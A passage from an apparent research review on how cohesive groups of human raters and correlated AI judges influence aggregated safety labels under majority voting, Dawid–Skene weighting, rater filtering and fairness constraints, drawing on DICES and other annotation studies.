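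Joining such a bloc can still be worthwhile. Suppose the ten voters hold a vote among themselves and then all back the winner. Each member's probability of being decisive rises from about 8% to 17%, because swaying the internal vote can move all ten votes. The probability falls to about 5% for each of the 100 outsiders and to about 6% on average across all 110 voters. Gelman and Katz prove that, in general, under random voting, a coalition makes its own members' votes more decisive but lowers the average for the population. *Annexations and alliances* finds that a voluntary bloc may benefit its members even if it has less power than its members had in total before joining.

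This advantage doesn't carry over to raters, who work separately and hold no internal vote. If ten raters happen to agree, one of them could change the label on her own only about 5% of the time, compared with 8% if all ten tossed coins. But she would be on the winning side 84% of the time, up from 54%.

### Whether real votes behave like coin tosses

Penrose's 84% depends on the other voters being independent and evenly balanced on average. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested these assumptions on election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). If voters tossed coins, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so by this rule its margin should have varied only about a sixth as much.

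For state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so margins were only slightly narrower in large states. The researchers found similarly weak relationships in elections to state legislatures and Congress, and in European national elections. They attribute this to local, regional and national swings, such as those caused by a recession or a scandal, which push many voters in the same direction.

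A simulation by Gelman and colleagues supports that explanation. They shifted each year's presidential results by congressional district so that the national average was an even split, then reassigned the districts to states at random. These steps removed the swings shared by voters across a state or the whole country. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if votes were coin tosses.

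Rating a chatbot's reply is very different from electing a president, and a panel of five is far smaller than an electorate, so we can learn little about labels from the exponents themselves. But the item being rated can move raters together, as a national swing moves voters. If a reply gives clear instructions for poisoning someone, nearly everyone will move towards "unsafe". Every group in the DICES table had an alpha above zero, and raters favoured "safe" overall, so their votes were neither independent nor evenly balanced.

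Felsenthal and Machover defend the coin-tossing model for another purpose, measuring the power that a voting rule gives a voter before we know anything about anyone's preferences. They distinguish this from power in actual votes. Their measure is a reasonable way to compare countries with different numbers of votes, but it can't settle the question about cohesive groups of raters. The rule gives every rater one vote, so any difference between equally large groups must come from how people actually vote.

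### What correlated votes are worth as evidence

Shared leanings also affect how much we learn from a majority. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, list its conditions: all voters are equally likely to be right, they decide independently, the majority wins, and both options are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. Under these conditions, if each voter is right more than half the time, the group's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows.

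If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84% and a vote of eleven 92%. The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the instructions mislead most people, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of five only 32%.

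The accuracy gained by majority voting depends on raters answering independently. Suppose three members of a five-person panel always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. They form a majority by themselves, so the other two votes never change the result, and the panel is right 70% of the time. Five independent raters with that same individual accuracy would reach the right majority answer 84% of the time.

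Real raters are rarely this similar, so we need a way to describe partial dependence. Score each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two raters' scores. If one rater's score has variance v, the average of n scores has this variance:

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent scores has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

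m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to only 4.8, and no group with this correlation can exceed five, because the effective number m never exceeds 1/ρ. Shared swings have the same effect on elections, and Gelman and colleagues note that the square-root rule generally requires votes that are independent or only weakly correlated. The effective number measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right.

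Cohesion can therefore give a group more weight in the count than its evidence justifies. If nine raters' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the group casts nine votes but provides about as much information as 1.8 independent raters. Ordinary causes of shared mistakes include misreading the instructions in the same way and seeing the same faulty machine suggestion.

Estimating this loss requires ρ, which measures how much raters' mistakes coincide after accounting for how hard each item is. We need a trusted answer key to estimate it. A group's alpha can't replace ρ in the formula, because two careful raters will often agree because both are right, and alpha counts that agreement too. Plurality size can't replace it either, since it can be high even when raters' votes are uncorrelated. The jury theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, so it doesn't apply when raters disagree because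 their values differ.

### When cohesion changes the label

A cohesive bloc wins far less often when the other voters, though still independent, lean against it. DICES has nine White men and 95 other raters. If nine people vote as a bloc and each of 95 others has a 50% chance of voting either way, the bloc wins about 82% of votes. If each of the 95 instead has a 65% chance of voting against the bloc, the opposing option leads among them by 28.5 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. The equally united bloc then wins only about 2% of the time.

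The table gives the probability that label A wins for a range of leanings among the 95, first when all nine vote for A and then when the nine split 6–3 for A. The probabilities are normal approximations that count a tie as half a win.

| Chance that each of the 95 chooses A | A wins if the nine vote 9–0 | A wins if the nine vote 6–3 | Gain from unanimity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | over 99% | over 99% | under 1 |
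| 55% | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| 50% | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 45% | 48% | 25% | 23 |
| 40% | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| 35% | 2% | under 1% | under 2 |

Unanimity adds six net votes in every row, but the resulting increase in A's chance of winning ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. The extra votes matter most when the other raters lean slightly against A, because six votes are then often enough to turn a narrow defeat into a win. When the other raters already favour A, it would usually win without the extra votes.

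A group's preferred label wins more often than it loses if the group's net votes for that label exceed the label's expected deficit among the other raters. The nine unanimous raters can offset an expected split of up to about 52–43 among the other 95. A larger group can offset a wider split. A unanimous third of the pool breaks even when three quarters of the others oppose it, since the whole pool is then evenly split.

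The same pattern appears on panels of three. If a group's pull raises the pool's average for A from 50% to 55%, A wins 7.5 percentage points more often. Raising the average from 90% to 95% adds only about two points, and raising it from 10% to 15% adds about three.

One result from voting theory seems to suggest that cohesion can harm a group. Zwillinger (2018), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, modelled the United States Senate of 2013, where ending a debate could take 60 votes. In the model, the Democrats had 53 votes, the Republicans 45 and independents two, and each party member followed the party's leader with a certain probability. When the Democrats wanted to end a debate and the Republicans opposed ending it, the Republicans' power rose as their own cohesion fell. When the roles were reversed, the Democrats' power rose as their cohesion fell.

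This happens largely because the model counts a vote toward power only to the extent that it is "in play". A senator who is certain to vote one way has no power by this definition, because nobody needs to bargain for that vote. The calculation also appears to swap the two parties' cohesion figures, so its exact values are unreliable. Raters don't bargain over labels, and someone who always says "safe" still adds one vote for "safe". Under majority vote with two options, switching a vote to a label can never make that label lose, so greater agreement on a label cannot reduce its chance of winning, though it may not increase it.

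How much a group gains across a dataset depends on which items its members agree on. For example, three groups of eight raters could each have a plurality size of 0.75 in a dataset where the 95 other raters are evenly divided on half the items and nearly unanimous on the rest. The first group is unanimous on the divided items and splits 4–4 on the others, and its preferred label wins about 79% of the divided items. The second group splits 6–2 on every item, and its preferred label wins about 66% of the divided items. The third group is unanimous only on the items that nearly everyone agrees about, and its 4–4 split on the divided items gives neither label an advantage.

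## Split categories and agreement-based weights

In a majority vote between two labels, a united minority loses whenever everyone else votes against it. It can still win under two common procedures. One is plurality voting over three or more labels, where the majority may split its votes. The other gives more weight to raters who agree with others, so a few raters can outweigh many.

### When objections fall under several labels

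Suppose ten raters label a reply as "safe", "hateful" or "harassing". Four choose "safe", three choose "hateful" and three choose "harassing". The plurality label is "safe", although six raters found the reply unacceptable. If the developer merges "hateful" and "harassing" into one label, "unacceptable", that label wins by 6 to 4.

A united minority wins a plurality vote if its label gets more votes than any other. When the majority divides evenly among k labels, the minority needs just over 1/(k + 1) of the votes, or just over a third with two rival labels and a fifth with four. An uneven division makes it harder for the minority to win. The four "safe" raters would tie if the other six split 4–2 and lose if the six split 5–1.

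The six raters look divided only because of the label list. Their plurality size is 0.5 with three labels and 1 after the merger, so a group's measured cohesion depends partly on how finely the developer has divided the answer that group prefers. A developer could also split the other four raters by replacing "safe" with "safe and helpful" and "safe but unhelpful".

On small panels, vote splitting mostly produces ties. With three labels, a label can win outright with less than half the votes only if the panel has at least seven raters, who could split 3–2–2. With four labels, five raters are enough (2–1–1–1). Three raters without a majority can only split 1–1–1, as they sometimes did in *SafeTutors*. A random tie-break would then pick "safe" a third of the time even if the other two raters objected.

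Asking in two steps avoids the problem. Raters first say whether the reply is acceptable, then what is wrong with it. In the example, six of the ten say the reply is unacceptable. If all ten answer the second question and the four who found the reply acceptable choose "harassing", that label wins 7–3. Those four would then decide the category despite losing the first vote, so a developer may prefer to ask only the raters who objected the second question.

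The result also depends on whether researchers combine answers before or after they count votes. In DICES, researchers combined each rater's answers first, so a single "yes" made that rater's judgement "unsafe". If they had instead taken a majority on each question, three raters who objected to harmful content and three others who objected to unfair bias would have lost both votes by 7 to 3, and the reply would have counted as safe. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling quotes with AI suggestions, counted votes separately for each label and gave a quote every label that at least three of five annotators had assigned. Under that rule, a quote can end up with no label even if every annotator gave it one.

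### "Unsure" answers and rating scales

The earlier example of 45 "safe", 40 "unsafe" and 19 "unsure" votes has at least three defensible outcomes. "Safe" wins by plurality, with or without the "unsure" votes. If the developer adds the "unsure" votes to the "unsafe" votes as a precaution, the reply fails by 59 to 45. If we order the answers from "safe" through "unsure" to "unsafe", the median is "unsure", because the two middle raters of the 104 both chose it. In DICES, only about six raters per conversation were unsure on average, so the choice of rule would matter mainly where "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly tied.

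Rating scales have more labels, so votes can split in more ways. Suppose ten raters score how offensive a comment is from 1 to 5. Four give it a 1, and the other six divide evenly among 3, 4 and 5. The most common score is 1, but the median is 3. In the D3 analysis described earlier, scores of 3 or more counted as offensive, so the comment would be offensive by its median score but not by its most common one.

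With an odd number of raters, the median is at least 3 exactly when more than half of them give a score of at least 3. Taking the median is therefore equivalent to a two-option vote at whatever cut-off the developer chooses, and a majority can't lose because its members chose different neighbouring scores. This only works for labels with a natural order, which "hateful" and "harassing" don't have.

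### How Dawid–Skene weights raters

Agreement-based weights can let a minority win even with only two labels. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a simple version in which a worker's weight is the share of past questions on which the worker agreed with the consensus. Someone who agreed on 90 of 100 questions has a weight of 0.9.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more elaborate method in 1979, and many later ones build on it. In simplified form, Dawid–Skene works as follows:

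1. Guess the label of every item. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes that the usual first guess is the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of items on which the rater matches the guessed labels.
3. Give each rater's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and relabel every item with the answer that has the most weight behind it.
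4. Go back to step 2 with the new labels, and stop when they no longer change.

The weight in step 3 comes from probability theory. If a rater is right 95% of the time, an "unsafe" vote from that rater is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely when the reply really is unsafe as when it is safe. For independent raters these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If three raters always agree and the method estimates that each is 95% accurate, their combined weight is 3 × ln 19 = 8.8. Four raters at 60% have a combined weight of 4 × ln 1.5 = 1.6, and it would take 22 such raters to outweigh the three. With the simpler weights from *Confident in the Crowd*, the three would still win, by 2.85 to 2.4, but a fifth rater at 60% would reverse the result.

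A rater at 50% has zero weight. Below 50% the weight is negative, so that rater's vote for "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe".

The full method keeps a probability for each label instead of a firm guess, and estimates a rater's error rates separately for each true label. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that this is still a weighted vote, but the weight depends on which answer the rater gives. For example, if a rater says "safe" for about 95% of safe replies and about 80% of unsafe ones, their "safe" vote has a weight of only ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 units, while their "unsafe" vote has a weight of ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. The full method therefore discounts a habit of saying "safe", which explained part of the cohesion of White men in DICES, but not agreement about particular replies. Plurality size counts both, so it is a poorer guide to influence here than under majority vote.

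### When raters make the same mistakes

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters make their errors independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this by arguing that crowd workers generally don't know one another, often live far apart and so don't influence each other. But strangers can misread an instruction in the same way or share the same values. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) derives limits on how often weighted votes go wrong, but these also rest on the Dawid–Skene model.

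The simplified Dawid–Skene method can produce less accurate labels than a majority vote when raters do not err independently. In one example, seven raters are each right about 70% of replies. Four of them err independently, and the other three always give the same answer. A majority vote is right 77% of the time. Dawid–Skene has no answer key, so it first compares each rater with the majority labels. The three who answer alike match those labels 92% of the time, and the other four match them 66% of the time. This gives the three a total weight of 7.4 and the four a total of 2.6, so the three decide every label, even when all four others disagree. In the next round the three match the labels perfectly, and the procedure ends with labels that are right only 70% of the time.

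If the three face ten independent raters instead of four, they still take over after a few more rounds, and accuracy falls from 89% to 70%. They do not take over a pool with 95 independent raters, where the majority is right about almost every reply. The three match that majority about 70% of the time, like everyone else, so they gain no extra weight. A cohesive group benefits only if it already shapes enough of the first guesses.

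The three raters in this calculation are identical, but the method can also go wrong when dependence is weaker. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three raters, two of whom tend to give the same answer. On one item these two disagree, and the third rater, who usually differs from both, sides with one of them. If we assume independence, the majority label has a 97% probability of being correct. Accounting for the dependence lowers this to 4%, because that combination of votes hardly ever occurs when the majority label is correct. The numbers are artificial, but both calculations use the correct error rates for every rater, so estimating accuracy more precisely would not solve the problem.

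These methods can improve labels on factual tasks. Suppose three careful raters are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, and four others guess at random. A majority vote of all seven is right 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote of the three careful raters alone. Dawid–Skene can find the careful raters without an answer key because they agree with one another more than the guessers do. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a similar example, in which many spammers overwhelm a few experts under majority voting.

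The same work has a second example in which majority voting does better than Dawid–Skene. Each worker is an expert on only one type of item, and Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to the experts on one type and mislabels the other. Something similar could happen if one group of raters recognises insults in a dialect that the rest of the pool doesn't know. We can't always tell from the votes alone whether three raters agree because they are careful or because they share a mistake. A few questions with known answers can settle this on factual tasks, but there may be no answer key for questions of value.

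### Scoring and removing raters

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a 2013 method, models careless answers directly. In its model, a rater either gives the correct label for an item or "spams", which means answering from personal habit, such as usually saying "safe". The method uses the votes to estimate how often each rater spams. Because the model allows only these two possibilities, a considered judgement that differs from the inferred label counts as spam.

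CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures, the rater's agreement with the combined labels and the rater's agreement with other raters. A rater with 0.3 on both gets 0.09. Disagreement on ambiguous items lowers the score less, which gives dissenters some protection. But agreement with high-scoring raters counts more, so raters who agree with one another also raise one another's scores.

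Developers can use such scores as weights or remove the lowest-scoring raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well removal works by comparing MACE, CrowdTruth and a filter based on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance. The data came from the DICES raters, including the 19 whom the dataset's creators had excluded, and from a survey of 207 crowd workers with 40 known spammers.

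MACE and the kappa filter worked best on DICES when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, while CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. In the survey, no method ever beat removing nobody. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, because beyond that point every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters.

Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out were usually less random than genuine raters because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Agreement-based filters can miss such spammers. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who always chose the most common answer, CrowdTruth and the kappa filter failed to remove them, because that answer matches many other raters' answers. MACE caught them all in DICES but not in the survey. A filter may therefore keep a bloc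 of raters who call everything "safe" and remove a careful rater who disagrees with them. The evidence is limited because only two of the 22 datasets the researchers considered still had the records they needed.

Munir and colleagues use the term "noisy sensor" fallacy for treating raters as faulty instruments whose differences are errors to correct. They add that aiming for high agreement scores gives people a reason to remove raters who disagree with the others.

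Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, examined how such a filter affects the cohesion of political groups. They measured agreement among American raters before and after removing everyone with a CrowdTruth score below 0.1. In one dataset, 803 raters had judged the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

| Group | Raters | Removed | Alpha before | Alpha after |
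|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 352 | 3 | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Republicans | 232 | 12 | 0.185 | 0.307 |
| Independents | 219 | 2 | 0.292 | 0.294 |

The filter removed 5% of Republicans but less than 1% of the other two groups. Removing 17 raters at random would remove about five Republicans on average, and the chance of removing twelve or more would be below one in a thousand. After filtering, Republicans went from having the lowest alpha of the three groups to having the highest, and the alpha of Republican men more than doubled, from 0.155 to 0.372.

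Some increase was inevitable, since CrowdTruth gives low scores to people who disagree with others. Pandita and colleagues describe it as designed to dissolve disagreements. They had no independent check on whether the twelve Republicans were careless or had different views. They also don't report how the filter changed the final labels. Republicans had slightly fewer votes afterwards but were more united, so their influence on the labels could have risen or fallen.

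The filter had no such political slant in the second dataset, in which 726 raters judged comments on YouTube videos from American cable news channels. It removed eight Democrats, nine Republicans and eight Independents, and alpha rose in all three groups.

Raters in the second dataset also guessed what members of another political group would find offensive, which the researchers call vicarious annotation. The researchers measured how well each group's most common guesses agreed with the other group's own most common labels, corrected for chance. Independents predicted Republicans' labels better than Democrats did (0.354 versus 0.247). Such guesses might help separate dissent from carelessness, because a rater who disagrees with a group but can predict its answers has probably read the comments.

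### Shared bias in small crowds

Even without weights or filters, a vote can amplify a bias that most raters share. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse bias related to the people an item is about, such as a defendant's race, regardless of the raters' own group. They measure it by the demographic parity gap, the difference in how often two classes of items receive a given label. An example is the difference in how often raters call comments toxic between those that mention a group facing discrimination and those that don't.

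They prove an upper limit on the gap after a majority vote. If all raters lean the same way, this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Suppose each rater independently calls 50% of the comments in one class toxic and 55% in the other. A majority vote widens this gap from 5 percentage points to 7.5 with panels of three, 9.3 with five and 13.3 with eleven. A slight shared leaning has the same effect as a group's pull in a two-option vote. The calculation assumes that comments within a class are equally hard to judge. The gap would grow less if most comments were plainly toxic or plainly harmless.

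Singer and colleagues also report simulations in which majority vote amplified the gap in crowds of fewer than 15 raters, a range that includes the usual panel of three to five. In larger crowds of mostly competent raters, the gap approached the one in the true labels. The simulations are weaker evidence than the proof because both labels were equally common and each simulated rater was equally accurate on both. Apart from ties and sampling noise, neither the raters nor the majority should have favoured one class.

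The researchers' remedy, FairCrowd, lets a developer set a maximum gap. It takes the share of votes for a label, or another estimate of the label's probability, and applies a different threshold to each class of items. With two equally large classes, the thresholds might become 55% and 45% instead of 50% for both. FairCrowd makes the smallest change that meets the limit. The researchers tested it on predictions, made by groups of 20 people, of whether each of 1,000 defendants would reoffend within two years. When they applied it to majority labels, the F1 score, a common accuracy measure, stayed stable whatever limit they set. But FairCrowd does not account for who cast the votes, so a cohesive group of raters would keep its influence within each class of items.

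The same experiments support weighting raters by their measured accuracy on factual questions when an answer key exists. These weights did better than majority vote on the defendants, whose later records were known, but majority vote did better on a set of toxicity labels. The researchers attribute the toxicity result to raters who were already reliable and to the difficulty of estimating accuracy for people who label only a few items.

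### AI judges as a bloc

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and these models share mistakes more than people usually do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of raters, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

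Across this and two similar datasets, Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable, so it could miss groups of people who make the same mistakes.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli found the highest correlation, 0.60, between a Claude and a Gemini model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer GPT, Claude and Grok models on pairs of responses. The three models were each right 91–93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

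More varied panels did better on the safety comparisons. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models to six leading commercial ones, the effective number of judges rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the share of correct majority decisions rose from 67% to 71%. They also warn that a low average correlation can hide a bloc. If only a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation may fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

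Dawid–Skene didn't solve the problem in Kohli's tests, but it did little harm. On the first dataset its labels were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority vote, and on another it did slightly better than majority vote. A bloc can take over, as in the seven-rater calculation, only if it stands out from more independent raters, and these nine judges all had correlated errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results by modelling the correlations directly. With six AI judges labelling toxic comments, majority vote was right 69% of the time, accuracy weights 72% and their best model 79%. The answer key was again a human majority label, so these percentages measure agreement with what most people said.

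These studies tested panels made up only of AI judges. On a mixed panel, three similar models could act much like the three identical raters among four independent people, and they might also score well for agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models generally agreed more with human majority labels than with individual human coders. A method that weights raters by their agreement with the consensus could therefore give the models considerable weight, although the comparison doesn't show whether they would get more than a typical person.

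AI models can also make human raters more cohesive without casting a vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions increased the overlap between the crowd labels and the model's own labels by roughly 40% or more, using the usual threshold of three votes out of five. When the suggestions were pre-filled, all five annotators were also significantly more likely to agree. A filter based on agreement would give these annotators high scores.

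## Whose judgements majority labels follow in annotation studies

Researchers often say that majority voting favours White men. Munir and colleagues conclude from earlier research that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, which they attribute to the largest group outvoting everyone else. DICES-350 makes it possible to test the effect of cohesion instead, because White men were only nine of its 104 raters but voted more cohesively than any other group. If cohesion generally helps a group decide the final labels, White men's choices should have matched those labels unusually often.

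### White men and everyone else in DICES

A group of n raters with a plurality size of s supplies an average of n × (2s − 1) net votes per item. For the nine White men this is 9 × (2 × 0.835 − 1), or about 6.0, and for the thirteen multiracial raters it is about 4.2. Some net votes would arise by chance, since nine people voting by coin toss would supply about 2.5 on average and thirteen would supply about 2.9. White men exceeded the chance level by 3.6 votes and multiracial raters by only 1.3, although there were four more multiracial raters.

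Voting agreement measures how closely a group's votes match those of other raters. For each of the 350 conversations, Prabhakaran and colleagues take the most common label within the group and the most common label among all raters outside it. They then calculate Krippendorff's alpha between the two lists of labels.

| Group | Raters | Net votes | Net votes from coin-tossing | Voting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
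| White | 25 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.552 |
| Black | 23 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 0.796 |
| Latine | 22 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 0.747 |
| Asian | 21 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.740 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.592 |
| White men | 9 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.446 |
| Multiracial men | 9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.562 |
| Asian women | 9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.543 |

White men had a voting agreement of 0.446. Of the groups analysed, only the four multiracial women scored lower (0.438), and four people are too few for their most common label to mean much.

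Small groups tend to have low voting agreement because a few stray votes can change their most common label, so the fairest comparison is among the three groups of nine. Of these, White men supplied the most net votes and had the lowest voting agreement. Similarly, White raters were the largest of the five racial groups and supplied the most net votes, but had the lowest voting agreement.

In the permutation test, the nine White men agreed with the other raters less than nine randomly chosen raters would, and the 25 White raters agreed less than 25 randomly chosen raters would. It is unclear which result remains significant after correction for multiple testing, because the one marked in the paper's table is for White raters, but the one identified in the text is for White men. The multiracial raters' score of 0.592 was not significantly low for a group of thirteen.

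Internal division and a distinct outlook can both lower a group's voting agreement with other raters. When nine Asian women split 5–4, one person's vote decides the group's label, which will sometimes differ from everyone else's by chance. White men's majority label wins by an average of six votes, so chance is less likely to explain their disagreement with others. Their strong preference for "safe" is a likelier explanation, because most of them probably chose it for some conversations that most other people considered unsafe.

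White men's lower voting agreement doesn't mean they were outvoted more often than other groups, because alpha, unlike a vote count, corrects for chance. Suppose the other raters' most common label is "safe" on 70% of conversations. A group that picks "safe" on 85% of them and has a voting agreement of 0.446 will match that label on about 80% of conversations. A group that picks "safe" on 65% and has a voting agreement of 0.592 will match it on only about 82%.

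Another measure in the same analysis, cross-negentropy, compares how two groups spread their votes without correcting for chance. White men scored 0.505, which put them closer to the other raters than any other group was. Both results can be true because White men and everyone else said "safe" most of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not report the share of conversations on which each group's choice matched the final label, which we would need to compare the groups' success.

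### Groups that lean towards one label

A group can match the final label often because its raters favour the more common label, not because they are cohesive. Suppose the final label is "safe" on 70% of items. Raters who say "safe" 80% of the time, whatever the content, will match the final label on 62% of items, while raters who say "unsafe" 80% of the time will match it on 38%. A group of either kind would be equally cohesive despite this difference.

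Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, estimated such leanings from the two DICES datasets combined, which contain about 101,000 judgements by 252 raters on 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model treats "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as steps on a scale. It accounts for each rater's personal tendency to see harm and each conversation's tendency to draw "unsafe" answers, and estimates the additional effects of race, gender, age and education. In one version these characteristics act separately, and in another the effect of race can depend on the others.

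Race made little difference on its own but mattered in combination with gender. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". A dataset that labelled both groups "Asian" would therefore combine opposite tendencies, and the category could look divided even if members of each group mostly agreed.

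The size of the differences also depended on the content of the conversation. In the model, Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of answering "unsafe" for conversations that experts considered benign and a 53% chance for extremely harmful ones, a rise of 33 percentage points. White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, so this could easily reflect the views of a few people. Letting race interact with other characteristics improved the model only slightly, raising the share of variation explained by its fixed predictors (including the round of data collection) from 28% to 30%.

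These estimates show how a group is likely to vote, but not whether its votes decided any labels. Even a very cohesive group can be outvoted if most raters in the pool tend to disagree with it.

### Race and group size

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz provide the most direct evidence that majority labels match White annotators' judgements more closely than Black annotators'. They studied a sentiment dataset in which 1,481 annotators had rated 14,071 texts, and reduced the ratings to positive or negative. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same texts. The average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference (p = 0.03). They found no significant difference between men and women, or among conservatives (0.40), moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38).

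The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Black annotator would match the majority labels better than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. The p-value may also be too low. The test's reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

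The scores themselves are hard to interpret because each text had only about four labels, and an annotator's own label counted towards the majority. If four people chose their labels by tossing coins, and another toss settled any tie, each of them would match the result 69% of the time, a kappa of about 0.38. An average near 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that the majority labels reflected anyone's view. This problem affects both racial groups and does not explain the gap between them. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the other people who rated the text would avoid it.

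Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz do not report how much the annotators within each racial group agreed with one another, so the gap could come from group size or from cohesion, as two invented cases show. In both, three other raters drawn at random from a large pool decide the label.

One group may match the majority label more often than another because it is larger or because it is more cohesive, and match rates alone don't show which. Suppose 80% of the pool belongs to one group and 20% to another, and the groups are equally cohesive: on a given text, 70% of the larger group say "positive" and 70% of the smaller group say "negative". Members of the larger group match the label 57% of the time and members of the smaller group 43%. Now suppose the groups are equally large and both lean towards "positive", one by 80% to 20% and the other by 60% to 40%. Members of the more cohesive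 group match the label 67% of the time and members of the less cohesive group 56%.

Group size is the more likely explanation for a pattern that Oesterling and colleagues found in DICES. They trained a simple rule-based model on each demographic group's majority labels and another on the whole pool's. Each rule lists features that together mark a conversation as unsafe. For instance, one rule unique to Millennials applied when a conversation contained a false claim presented as fact and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject.

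The researchers then looked at conversations that a group had called unsafe but the whole pool had called safe, and counted how many the group's unique rules could explain. The rules explained fewer of these conversations for women, White raters, Generation Z raters and people with a college degree, who were the largest groups in their categories. Oesterling and colleagues infer that these groups' rules are closer to those behind the majority vote.

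We would expect majority labels to follow large groups even if all groups were equally cohesive, since a large group supplies many of the votes. Gender is the simplest case because DICES-350 has only two gender groups. Voting agreement between men and women is 0.800 whichever group we start from. The 57 women were slightly less cohesive than the 47 men, with a plurality size of 0.685 against 0.707, but because there were more of them, they supplied slightly more net votes per conversation on average, about 21.1 against 19.5. These averages don't show which group's judgement became the majority label when the two groups disagreed.

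The two analyses count different things, which may explain why the result for White raters seems to conflict with their low voting agreement. Oesterling and colleagues counted a disagreement only if the group said "unsafe" and the pool said "safe". White men made up more than a third of the White raters and strongly favoured "safe", so many of the White raters' disagreements probably went the other way and were not counted. Oesterling and colleagues also used all 123 original raters.

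### Groups of equal size judging images

Rastogi and colleagues largely removed differences in group size in their image study, where each of five ethnic groups made up about a fifth of the raters. To simulate a panel drawn entirely from one group, they sampled five ratings from that group and five from everyone else for each prompt-image pair. They averaged the harm scores in each set and treated the set's verdict as unsafe if the average passed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs on which the group's verdict differed from everyone else's in the same direction in at least half of the repetitions.

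The largest differences were in the 450 pairs that might show bias, such as a stereotype about a religion. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 pairs that panels of other people considered safe. Panels of White raters missed 17 pairs that panels of non-White raters flagged. Panels of women flagged more than panels of men in every category of harm, and they also flagged most of what the men flagged.

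Cohesion does not explain these differences well. Black raters had a GAI of 1.12 and Latinx raters only 0.99, yet each group's panels differed from those of other raters on a similar number of bias pairs. White raters had a GAI of 1.06, but their panels tended to miss bias that others saw.

Average severity probably matters more. When Rastogi and colleagues compared how harmful individual raters found the images themselves, a Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When the verdict depends on an average of five scores, even a small shift like this can change it for an image close to the threshold.

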